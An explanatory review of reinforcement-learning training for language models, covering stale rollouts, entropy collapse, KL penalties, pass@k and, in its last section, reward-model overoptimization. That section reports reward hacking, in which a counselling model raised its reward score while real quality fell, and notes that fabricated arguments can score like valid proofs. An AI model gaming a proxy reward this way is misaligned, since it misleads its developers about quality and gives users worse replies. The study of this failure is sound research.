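### Why developers accept stale rollouts

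Some responses take much longer to generate than others. In *synchronous* training, an update cannot start until the slowest response in the batch is finished, so many processors sit idle. In *asynchronous* training, some processors, called samplers, generate responses continuously while others update the weights and send the samplers each new version. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) timed both arrangements on six graphics processors. An update took about 97 seconds in synchronous training and 26 seconds in asynchronous training.

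Staleness arises in two ways. One is batch reuse: if the optimiser takes 16 updates from one round of sampling, the last update uses responses from a policy that is 15 updates old. The other is asynchrony, because the policy changes while a response is being written and again while the finished response waits in a queue. For a response of $T$ tokens, the average staleness is

$$\bar{k}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

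where $v_t$ is the version of the policy that wrote token $t$, $c$ is the version when the response was finished, and $j$ is the version that trains on it. Suppose version 100 writes the first half of a response, version 102 writes the second half, and version 105 trains on it. The average staleness is 4, of which 1 comes from generation and 3 from waiting.

Even moderate staleness can slow learning. Li, Ling and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with different staleness limits. Higher limits slowed early progress per update, most clearly at a limit of eight. Asynchronous training can still be faster overall because each update takes much less time.

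### Effective sample size

The standard correction for staleness weights each response by its importance ratio. Small changes in token probabilities compound over the length of a response, so these weights can become very uneven. If each token's probability rises by 0.3%, a 1,000-token response gets a weight of about 20.

*Effective sample size* measures how many responses really contribute to an update:

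$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of eight equally weighted responses is 8. If seven have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 20, it falls to 27² / 407, or about 1.8, so the update is about as noisy as one based on two responses. This approximation works best when a response's weight is only weakly related to its gradient.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tracked the effective sample size while training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with rollouts up to ten updates old. They capped each response's weight at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest among the clipping and masking methods they tried. The effective sample size still declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy jumped, and training reward and validation accuracy dropped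 sharply. In the example above, the same cap would raise the effective sample size only from 1.8 to 3.2.

The effective sample size and the KL divergence both measure the gap between the two policies, so we would expect them to change together whatever caused the collapse. Huang and colleagues got better evidence by making the updates less noisy. Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps the cap and makes two changes.

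The first change is to lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. The rate is proportional to the square root of the effective sample size divided by the batch size, relative to the same fraction in fresh data. In the example, an effective sample size of 1.8 in a batch of 8 would cut the learning rate to about 47% of its usual value.

The other change is a new baseline for the advantages:

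$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log probability of response $i$, and $R_i$ is its reward. Suppose only the response with a weight of 20 is correct, and all eight gradients are the same size. With the ordinary average reward of 0.125 as the baseline, that response contributes 20 × 0.875 = 17.5 times its gradient. The new baseline is about 0.98, which reduces the contribution to about 0.34, so one response no longer dominates the update. Measuring the gradient of each response made training steps 19% longer and increased memory use by 14%.

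Either change alone improved stability and accuracy on MATH, and the combination worked best. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. VCPO matched or nearly matched synchronous training on three tasks:

| Task | Maximum staleness | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
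|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The claimed 2.5-fold speed-up is based on the last row, where the asynchronous run had 220 updates and the other run had 300. Per update, the asynchronous run was about 1.8 times as fast.

VCPO also remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old, but the time savings had already levelled off at ten, so there was little practical reason to go that far. In another test, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a maximum staleness of 12, most competing methods collapsed. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran that test on older graphics processors that widen the training-inference mismatch, so staleness may not explain all of those failures.

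### Keeping the queue short

VCPO trains on old rollouts but makes the updates more conservative. Developers can also keep rollouts from getting so old. When the samplers produce rollouts faster than the training software can use them, the rollouts pile up in a queue. They get older with each update, and the backlog doesn't speed up training.

Li, Ling and colleagues' method, PACE, discards surplus responses from the queue. If the queue holds 120 responses and the target is 90, PACE aims to reject a quarter of them, and it smooths this fraction over time to avoid abrupt changes. In choosing which to reject, PACE counts waiting time in full but gives less weight to generation time if the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text written so far. Rejecting responses based on total age alone would remove too many long ones, which often come from harder problems.

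They compared PACE with synchronous training, unfiltered asynchronous training and M2PO, a method that ignores tokens with extreme importance ratios. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 8-billion-parameter model, no tools | 4-billion-parameter model, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
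| PACE, ranking by plain age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Unfiltered asynchronous training lowered scores by about 5 percentage points without tools and 16 with them. The two results come from different models, but the gap suggests that agents may need fresher data. Huang and colleagues also set a much lower limit on sample age for their tool-use experiment, because its rollouts were longer and the tool calls were less familiar to the model.

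PACE added about two seconds to each 26-second update. On the task without tools, it matched the performance of synchronous training with 47% less GPU time. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 updates, chosen using the same benchmarks, so they don't show how long the gains would last.

### A thousand updates from one round of sampling

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further with batch reuse, making 1,024 updates from each round of sampling, where standard GRPO often makes about four. Each update used responses to a different set of 32 prompts, but all the responses in a round came from the same frozen policy.

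With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a growing share of tokens had ratios outside the range, and accuracy levelled off early. When Tian and colleagues widened the limits to 0 and 5, the model learned quickly but later collapsed. The stale responses still contained useful information, but training on all of it made the model unstable.

They traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Repeated updates had made some tokens in these responses extremely unlikely, with importance ratios below a threshold such as 0.0001. Removing only those tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did, even though the later tokens' ratios were not especially small.

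The reason is that GRPO weights each token separately. Suppose the probability of one token has fallen from 0.2 to 0.00001, a ratio of 0.00005, and the ratio of a later token is 0.9. GRPO gives the later token a weight of 0.9. A full correction would also account for how rarely the current policy would reach that point in the text. If all the other ratios were 1, the correct weight would be 0.00005 × 0.9 = 0.000045, 20,000 times smaller. The optimiser therefore makes large changes to how the model continues text it would almost never write.

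Their method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the wide limits but drops any response with a negative advantage once one of its tokens falls below the threshold. It completed 4,096 updates with only four rounds of sampling. The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the number of updates per round in brackets:

| Model | GRPO (4) | GRPO (1,024) | Mu-GRPO (1,024) | Hours, GRPO (4) | Hours, Mu-GRPO |
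|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

Mu-GRPO trained 1.53 times as fast as standard GRPO on average. It saved the most time on Qwen3-Base-8B, but scored about two points lower than standard GRPO on that model. In a single coding test, it scored 38.6% to standard GRPO's 39.3% and took less than half the time. The mathematics scores, like PACE's, come from the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks.

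Fresh samples still helped: when Tian and colleagues used a single round of sampling for all 4,096 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 48.0% for four rounds. In another experiment, they generated one fixed set of responses and varied only the batch size. Training with small batches gave 1,259 updates and 44.2% accuracy, while large batches gave 157 updates and 41.9%, so the benefit of more updates outweighed the harm from staler samples.

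### Up to 16 updates per batch

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, tried to make old tokens safer to use by treating some of them as if the current policy had written them. Their method, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), chooses these tokens by rejection sampling. At each position, it finds the largest importance ratio among the most likely tokens, then accepts the sampled token with a probability equal to that token's own ratio divided by the largest one. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, while rejected tokens stay in training with their usual ratio.

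For example, suppose two possible tokens each had a probability of 0.5 at sampling and now have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their ratios of current to old probability are 1.2 and 0.8. SIS accepts the first token every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so the first makes up 60% of accepted tokens, which matches its probability under the current policy.

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that accepted tokens need no correction. This is true of the accepted tokens alone, but training also uses the rejected ones. In the example, the total weights of the two tokens average 0.5 and 0.47, whereas an exact correction would give 0.6 and 0.4. In effect, SIS weakens the correction, which also makes it less erratic.

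On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SIS raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6% with GRPO and from 51.2% to 55.1% with DAPO. Li, Li and colleagues then compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch. Training with SIS did better than training without it at every level, but with or without SIS, accuracy fell as the number of updates rose and the samples became staler.

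### Is the importance ratio necessary?

If weakening the correction can help, perhaps training can do without it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, point out that the ratio does two jobs in PPO and GRPO. The gradient for one token is

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\;A_t\;r_t\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

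The ratio $r_t$ scales the update to correct for staleness. It also determines whether clipping blocks the update, which happens when $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0.

They removed one job at a time while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, with two updates per batch. Setting the scaling factor to 1 but keeping the clipping hardly affected stability and made learning only slightly worse. Removing the clipping but keeping the scaling made training unstable. The scaling was also unnecessary in three GRPO variants, including DAPO. In one of the three, Dr. GRPO, removing the clipping did no harm over 300 steps either. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues suggest that its smaller updates make clipping less necessary.

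They then replaced the ratio altogether. Their method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), skips responses to which the current policy already gives a high average probability per token, above about 0.86. The reasoning is that changing a token's probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same small change has about 13 times as much effect at a probability of 0.98 as at 0.5. LGPO made training about 18% faster because it doesn't need the old policy's probabilities, which the usual setup recomputes with the training software. LGPO's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 26.0% on the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.5% for GRPO, and 34.0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.0% for GRPO.

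With 16 updates per batch on Countdown, LGPO finished with a reward of 0.76 and GRPO with 0.66, and both runs were stable. Zhang, Kim and colleagues expect LGPO to get worse with much more reuse, because the correction it leaves out becomes more important as the policies diverge.

GRPO also collapsed in Zhang, Kim and colleagues' experiments when they took only one update per batch. Clipping has no effect in that case, and they blame the lack of any limit on the updates. The training-inference mismatch is another possible cause. In the VeXact experiments, which removed that mismatch, a run with one update per batch and no clipping kept improving. Zhang, Kim and colleagues did not test their setup with matching training and inference software, so either explanation could be right.

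### Do the findings conflict?

The studies cover different ranges of staleness:

| Study | Models | Tasks | Staleness tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Dense, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Mathematics, puzzles, mathematics with tools | Up to 128 updates old |
| Li, Ling and colleagues | Dense, 4 and 8 billion; mixture-of-experts, 30 billion | Mathematics, with and without tools | Limits of up to 8 |
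| Tian and colleagues | Dense, 1.7 to 8 billion | Mathematics, one coding test | Up to 4,096 updates per round |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Dense, 8 billion, in the staleness test | Mathematics | 4 to 16 updates per batch |
| Zhang, Kim and colleagues | Dense, 1.5 and 3 billion | Puzzles, mathematics | 1 to 16 updates per batch |

These differences explain much of the dispute over the importance ratio. After one or two updates, most ratios are close to 1, so leaving them out changes little. After hundreds of updates, the ratios carry more information but also make the updates noisier. Tian and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Ordinary clipping kept training stable even with 1,024 updates per round, as Zhang, Kim and colleagues would predict, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. Recovering that accuracy with Mu-GRPO required using the ratios to identify the dangerous responses.

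The case against the ratio also applies only to staleness. Zhang, Kim and colleagues recomputed the old probabilities with the training software, so their ratio never included the training-inference mismatch. Their result is therefore not a reason to drop the correction for that mismatch. Zheng and colleagues' mixture-of-experts runs needed that correction to stay stable.

Studies disagree more clearly about M2PO. Tian and colleagues found that it came close to standard GRPO on most models, even with 1,024 updates per round. In Huang and colleagues' test with rollouts up to 12 updates old, it was unstable and sometimes discarded nearly every token. They suggest that M2PO did worse in their asynchronous system because each batch mixed responses of different ages, some of them written by several versions of the policy. The older graphics processors may also have contributed.

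The number of updates is a poor guide to how stale the data are. A large learning rate can move the policy further in ten updates than a small one does in a hundred, so a limit that is safe for one system may be too loose for another. Developers can measure staleness more directly by checking how much the probabilities of the sampled text have changed, as PACE does, or by tracking the effective sample size.

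## Why do outputs become less varied, and does a penalty on drift help?

A policy can stop improving because its answers have become too alike, even when rollouts are fresh and both programs compute the same probabilities. *DAPO* (2025) describes early GRPO runs at ByteDance and Tsinghua University in which entropy fell quickly and the responses to some prompts were nearly identical, which left GRPO with little to compare. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar decline in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

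### How reinforcement concentrates probability

Rewarding a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. Suppose that at some point in a response the policy samples token A 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If A leads to correct answers more often, the update makes A more likely, and entropy falls to 0.33 by the time A reaches 90%. If B leads to correct answers more often, entropy rises to 0.69 when the two are equally likely, then falls as B becomes more likely than A.

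Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a formula for this. After one update with learning rate $\eta$, the entropy at a point $s$ in the text changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{H}(s)\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left(\log\pi_\theta(a|s),\ \pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,a)\right)$$

where $a$ stands for a possible next token and $A(s,a)$ for its advantage. The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens also tend to have the higher advantages. The derivation treats every token at every position as having its own adjustable score, whereas in a real network all of them share the same weights. Even so, when Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the measured covariance closely tracked the fall in entropy. It stayed positive for the whole run, so entropy kept falling.

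A pretrained model tends to be right more often when it is more confident, so the covariance is positive from the start. The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. A few tokens also had far more effect than the rest. On a per-token version of the measure, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

Low entropy then limits learning, because the optimiser can reinforce only what the policy samples. If a better approach appears in 0.1% of responses, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight responses will contain it. Meanwhile, the familiar approach gets all the reinforcement, which makes the better one even rarer.

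*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists biases from clipping and from the model's architecture as other causes, and proposes one more, the accumulation of noise over a long run. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the choice between BF16 and FP16 affects entropy, so a sharp drop in entropy may be a symptom of the numerical problems that cause collapse.

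### Can entropy predict where a run will stop?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. They fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $\mathcal{H}$ with a curve that has only two coefficients:

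$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}+b$$

The curve predicts that as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0, accuracy rises by about $0.65a$ to its ceiling of $b-a$. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model and data, and in the Qwen2.5 family the coefficients changed smoothly with model size. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

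The curve applies only to runs in which nothing else controls entropy, and Cui and colleagues note that other models and off-policy data have produced different patterns. It also doesn't show that lower entropy causes the gains, since both change during training.

Comparisons between algorithms also suggest caution in treating low entropy as a failure. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems. The best of the other methods reached 77.2%, but keeping more entropy did not reliably give higher accuracy. A policy that has learned a good method should become more certain. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, counts falling entropy as a collapse only if the decline is sustained and the reward has stopped rising.

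### Remedies and their side effects

The oldest remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective being maximised. Cui and colleagues found that its effect was very sensitive to the coefficient. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy grow uncontrollably. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. The bonus rewards spreading probability across any alternatives, whether they are promising or nonsensical.

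The right amount of pressure to keep outputs varied can also change during a run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a bonus whose coefficient adjusts to keep entropy above a threshold. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that correct and incorrect responses affect entropy differently as training proceeds, and they use a feedback controller to regulate it. In *Long-MDR*, developers wait for a collapse, return to the last checkpoint before it, and resume with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. They avoid a strong bonus from the start because it can disrupt training that is going well.

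*STARE* (2026) reports that raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities before sampling, only delays the loss of entropy. Arithmetic suggests this is because a higher temperature still leaves very unlikely tokens rare. At a temperature of 1.2, a token with a 1% probability appears about 2.1% of the time. Once training has reduced its probability to 0.01%, the same temperature raises it only to about 0.05%.

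*DAPO* changes the clipping instead, raising the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from the usual 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower limit at 0.8. With a limit of 1.2, clipping removes the upward gradient for a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 once it passes 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. The effect of the higher limit compounds over rounds of sampling. If a rare token reached its limit in ten successive rounds, its probability would grow about 12-fold instead of 6-fold.

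The lower limit has the opposite effect because it stops the optimiser from pushing the probability of rejected tokens all the way to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this by removing one limit at a time. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

In *DAPO*'s experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the higher limit raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%. The full set of changes raised the score from 30% to 50%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from filtering out prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

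Cui and colleagues act only on the tokens with the highest covariance. *Clip-Cov* leaves a random 0.02% of tokens, drawn from the high-covariance ones, out of the update. *KL-Cov* keeps the top 0.02% to 0.2% in the update but penalises them for moving away from the policy that sampled them. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
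|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with an upper limit of 1.28 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

With the higher clipping limit, accuracy improved early but later levelled off and declined. On the larger model, the final score was much higher than plain GRPO's on AIME 2024 (35.6% against 21.8%) but lower on MATH-500 (77.2% against 84.2%).

The covariance methods don't guarantee stability in longer runs. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown to the maximum length, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response then failed, so most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, and the model never recovered.

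### Putting the KL penalty in the reward or the loss

A KL penalty restrains drift from a reference model, so we might expect it to preserve variety as well. Its effect depends first on how the software estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. With $\rho_t=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})/\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$, the two common estimators are

$$\text{K1}_t=-\log\rho_t\qquad\qquad\text{K3}_t=\rho_t-1-\log\rho_t$$

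Both give the right divergence on average. K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy, so many developers prefer it.

The estimate can go in either the reward or the loss. In the reward, it is a fixed number that reduces a token's score. In the loss, which the optimiser minimises, the software differentiates the estimate directly but does not account for how changing the weights also changes which responses the policy will sample. An estimator with the right average can therefore still push the weights in the wrong direction.

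Take a reference model that gives tokens A and B 50% each, and a policy that has moved to 80% and 20%. K1 is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, while K3 is 0.10 for A and 0.58 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.19, the true divergence. The table shows how strongly each version pulls A's score back towards the reference, next to the results that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, got from training on fresh samples:

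| Version | Average pull in the example | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22, the correct value | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several settings |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08, away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |

K3 in the reward fails because it penalises B more than A, although B is already too rare. K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the loss, the version in GRPO, pushes in the right direction but by the wrong amount, because it follows the gradient of a different divergence, the one measured from the reference model to the policy.

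Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics. With a coefficient of 0.05, using K1 in the reward worked better than using K3 in the loss for both models. Qwen's average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. Llama's was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. The advantage of K1 in the reward was therefore fairly consistent, but the claim that it helps mainly on unfamiliar tasks held only for Qwen.

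### Is the penalty worth keeping?

*DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Several results support dropping it. Larger penalty coefficients lowered accuracy in Shah and colleagues' runs, and accuracy also fell when Cui and colleagues used a KL penalty to hold entropy steady.

A penalty on drift may not protect variety. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added one with a coefficient of 0.001. The model was about as accurate on a single attempt as without the penalty, but much less likely to solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts.

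The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Suppose the policy stops giving half of the reference model's responses, measured by probability, and keeps the other half in their original proportions. The divergence is then $\log 2$, or 0.69, for a whole response, which lowers the reward by only 0.0007 at that coefficient. The penalty is therefore very small when the policy loses alternatives, though it is large when the policy writes text that the reference model would almost never write.

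The argument for keeping the penalty is strongest when the data are stale. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, with the sampler up to 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the model being trained. With a coefficient of 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training that had been unstable without a penalty. All four versions of the penalty are biased on off-policy data, but these two still worked best. Developers may also want the penalty to limit exploitation of a flawed reward model or to protect skills the model learned earlier.

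One compromise is a *reference reset*, which periodically replaces the reference model, as DeepSeek did when training R1-Zero. The penalty then limits how quickly the policy can move but not how far it can eventually go. Shah and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, which shows that long training with resets can work but not that it worked because of the resets.

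For reasoning tasks with a reliable verifier and fresh samples, the evidence favours a very small penalty or none. With stale samples, a small K1 penalty in the reward is a reasonable safeguard, and resets reduce its drawbacks.

### Does training add abilities or only narrow the sampling?

If training mainly makes likely answers likelier, it may teach a model nothing that it couldn't already do. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. They generate $n$ responses to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

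$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

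Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems, and the scores are for problems held out of training:

| Step | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
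| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came by step 150. By then, pass@256 had barely changed on Omni-MATH and had risen slightly on MATH500. Most of the narrowing came later, when single-attempt accuracy improved much less. With repeated sampling, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. A version that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

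Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had occasionally solved 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. The programming results are similar, and guesswork is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

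Lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026; RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) finds that the loss is mainly on problems that the base model solves unreliably but can solve given many attempts.

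*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion that nothing new is learned. It attributes the decline in pass@256 to continued training on problems the policy can already solve, and this decline could hide gains on other problems. A noticeable fraction of the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these occasionally, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Training only on the hardest prompts, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested, while training on easier prompts could lower it.

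*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. A long solution works only if every step does, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the chances for each step. With 50 steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so a set of 256 attempts will almost always contain no success. If training raises each step to 95%, the solution succeeds 7.7% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

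Evidence about the models' internals is still narrow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the probabilities of the final outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. That fits the view that training sharpens existing skills, at least for arithmetic. Yue and colleagues' runs were short, which leaves open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base model can do.

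The algorithm that gives the best single answers may not give the best coverage, meaning the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO had the best single-answer accuracy on MATH500 among the 7-billion-parameter models, but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64 (94.0% against 92.6%). Single-answer accuracy matters to a user who sees one answer, while coverage matters more when a verifier can pick the correct answer out of many, or when developers plan to keep training the model and need it to keep producing new approaches.

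## Why can quality fall while a reward model's score rises?

No program can check whether a short story is good or a counsellor's reply is helpful, so developers who train models for such work often rely on reward models. A reward model's score can keep rising after quality has started to fall. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor would. Its reward-model score rose steadily over 200 updates, but its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". Another model they trained, to write stories, ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all of them, whatever the prompt.

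The optimiser raises the *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for a better measure of quality called the *gold reward*. Developers can rarely measure the gold reward for every rollout, so researchers usually approximate it with a benchmark or a much larger model.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model learns from pairs of responses by turning the difference between their scores into a predicted preference. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that annotators prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

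$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right)}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that annotators prefer one to the other. Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice that annotators made. If the preferred response scores one point less than the rejected one, $P$ is 27%, and the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.73, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other. Once the preferred response leads by three points, $P$ is 95% and the magnitude falls to 0.05.

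The comparisons cover only the kinds of responses that annotators saw, which typically come from the policy before reinforcement learning. The counselling reward model agreed with 78.5% of the preferences in its test set, but that figure doesn't show how well the model scores the unusual responses a policy may produce after hundreds of updates.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Responses with very high proxy scores will tend to have both high quality and lucky noise. Their expected gold reward is

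$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}=s]=s\,\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold})+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 3. The improvement is smaller than it looks, but quality still rises with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that noise of this kind can't explain why gold reward eventually falls.

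The fall is attributed mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that length is always good. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, even when extra text no longer helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as a form of compression that reduces many things people care about to a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score.

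Rare errors in the reward model matter because the optimiser reinforces whatever scores well. If the model greatly overrates one response in 10,000, its accuracy on a test set will hardly change. But if training doubled the probability of those responses in each round, they would make up more than half of the policy's output after 13 rounds.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this process using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. This model supplied the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and recorded the policy's proxy and gold scores.

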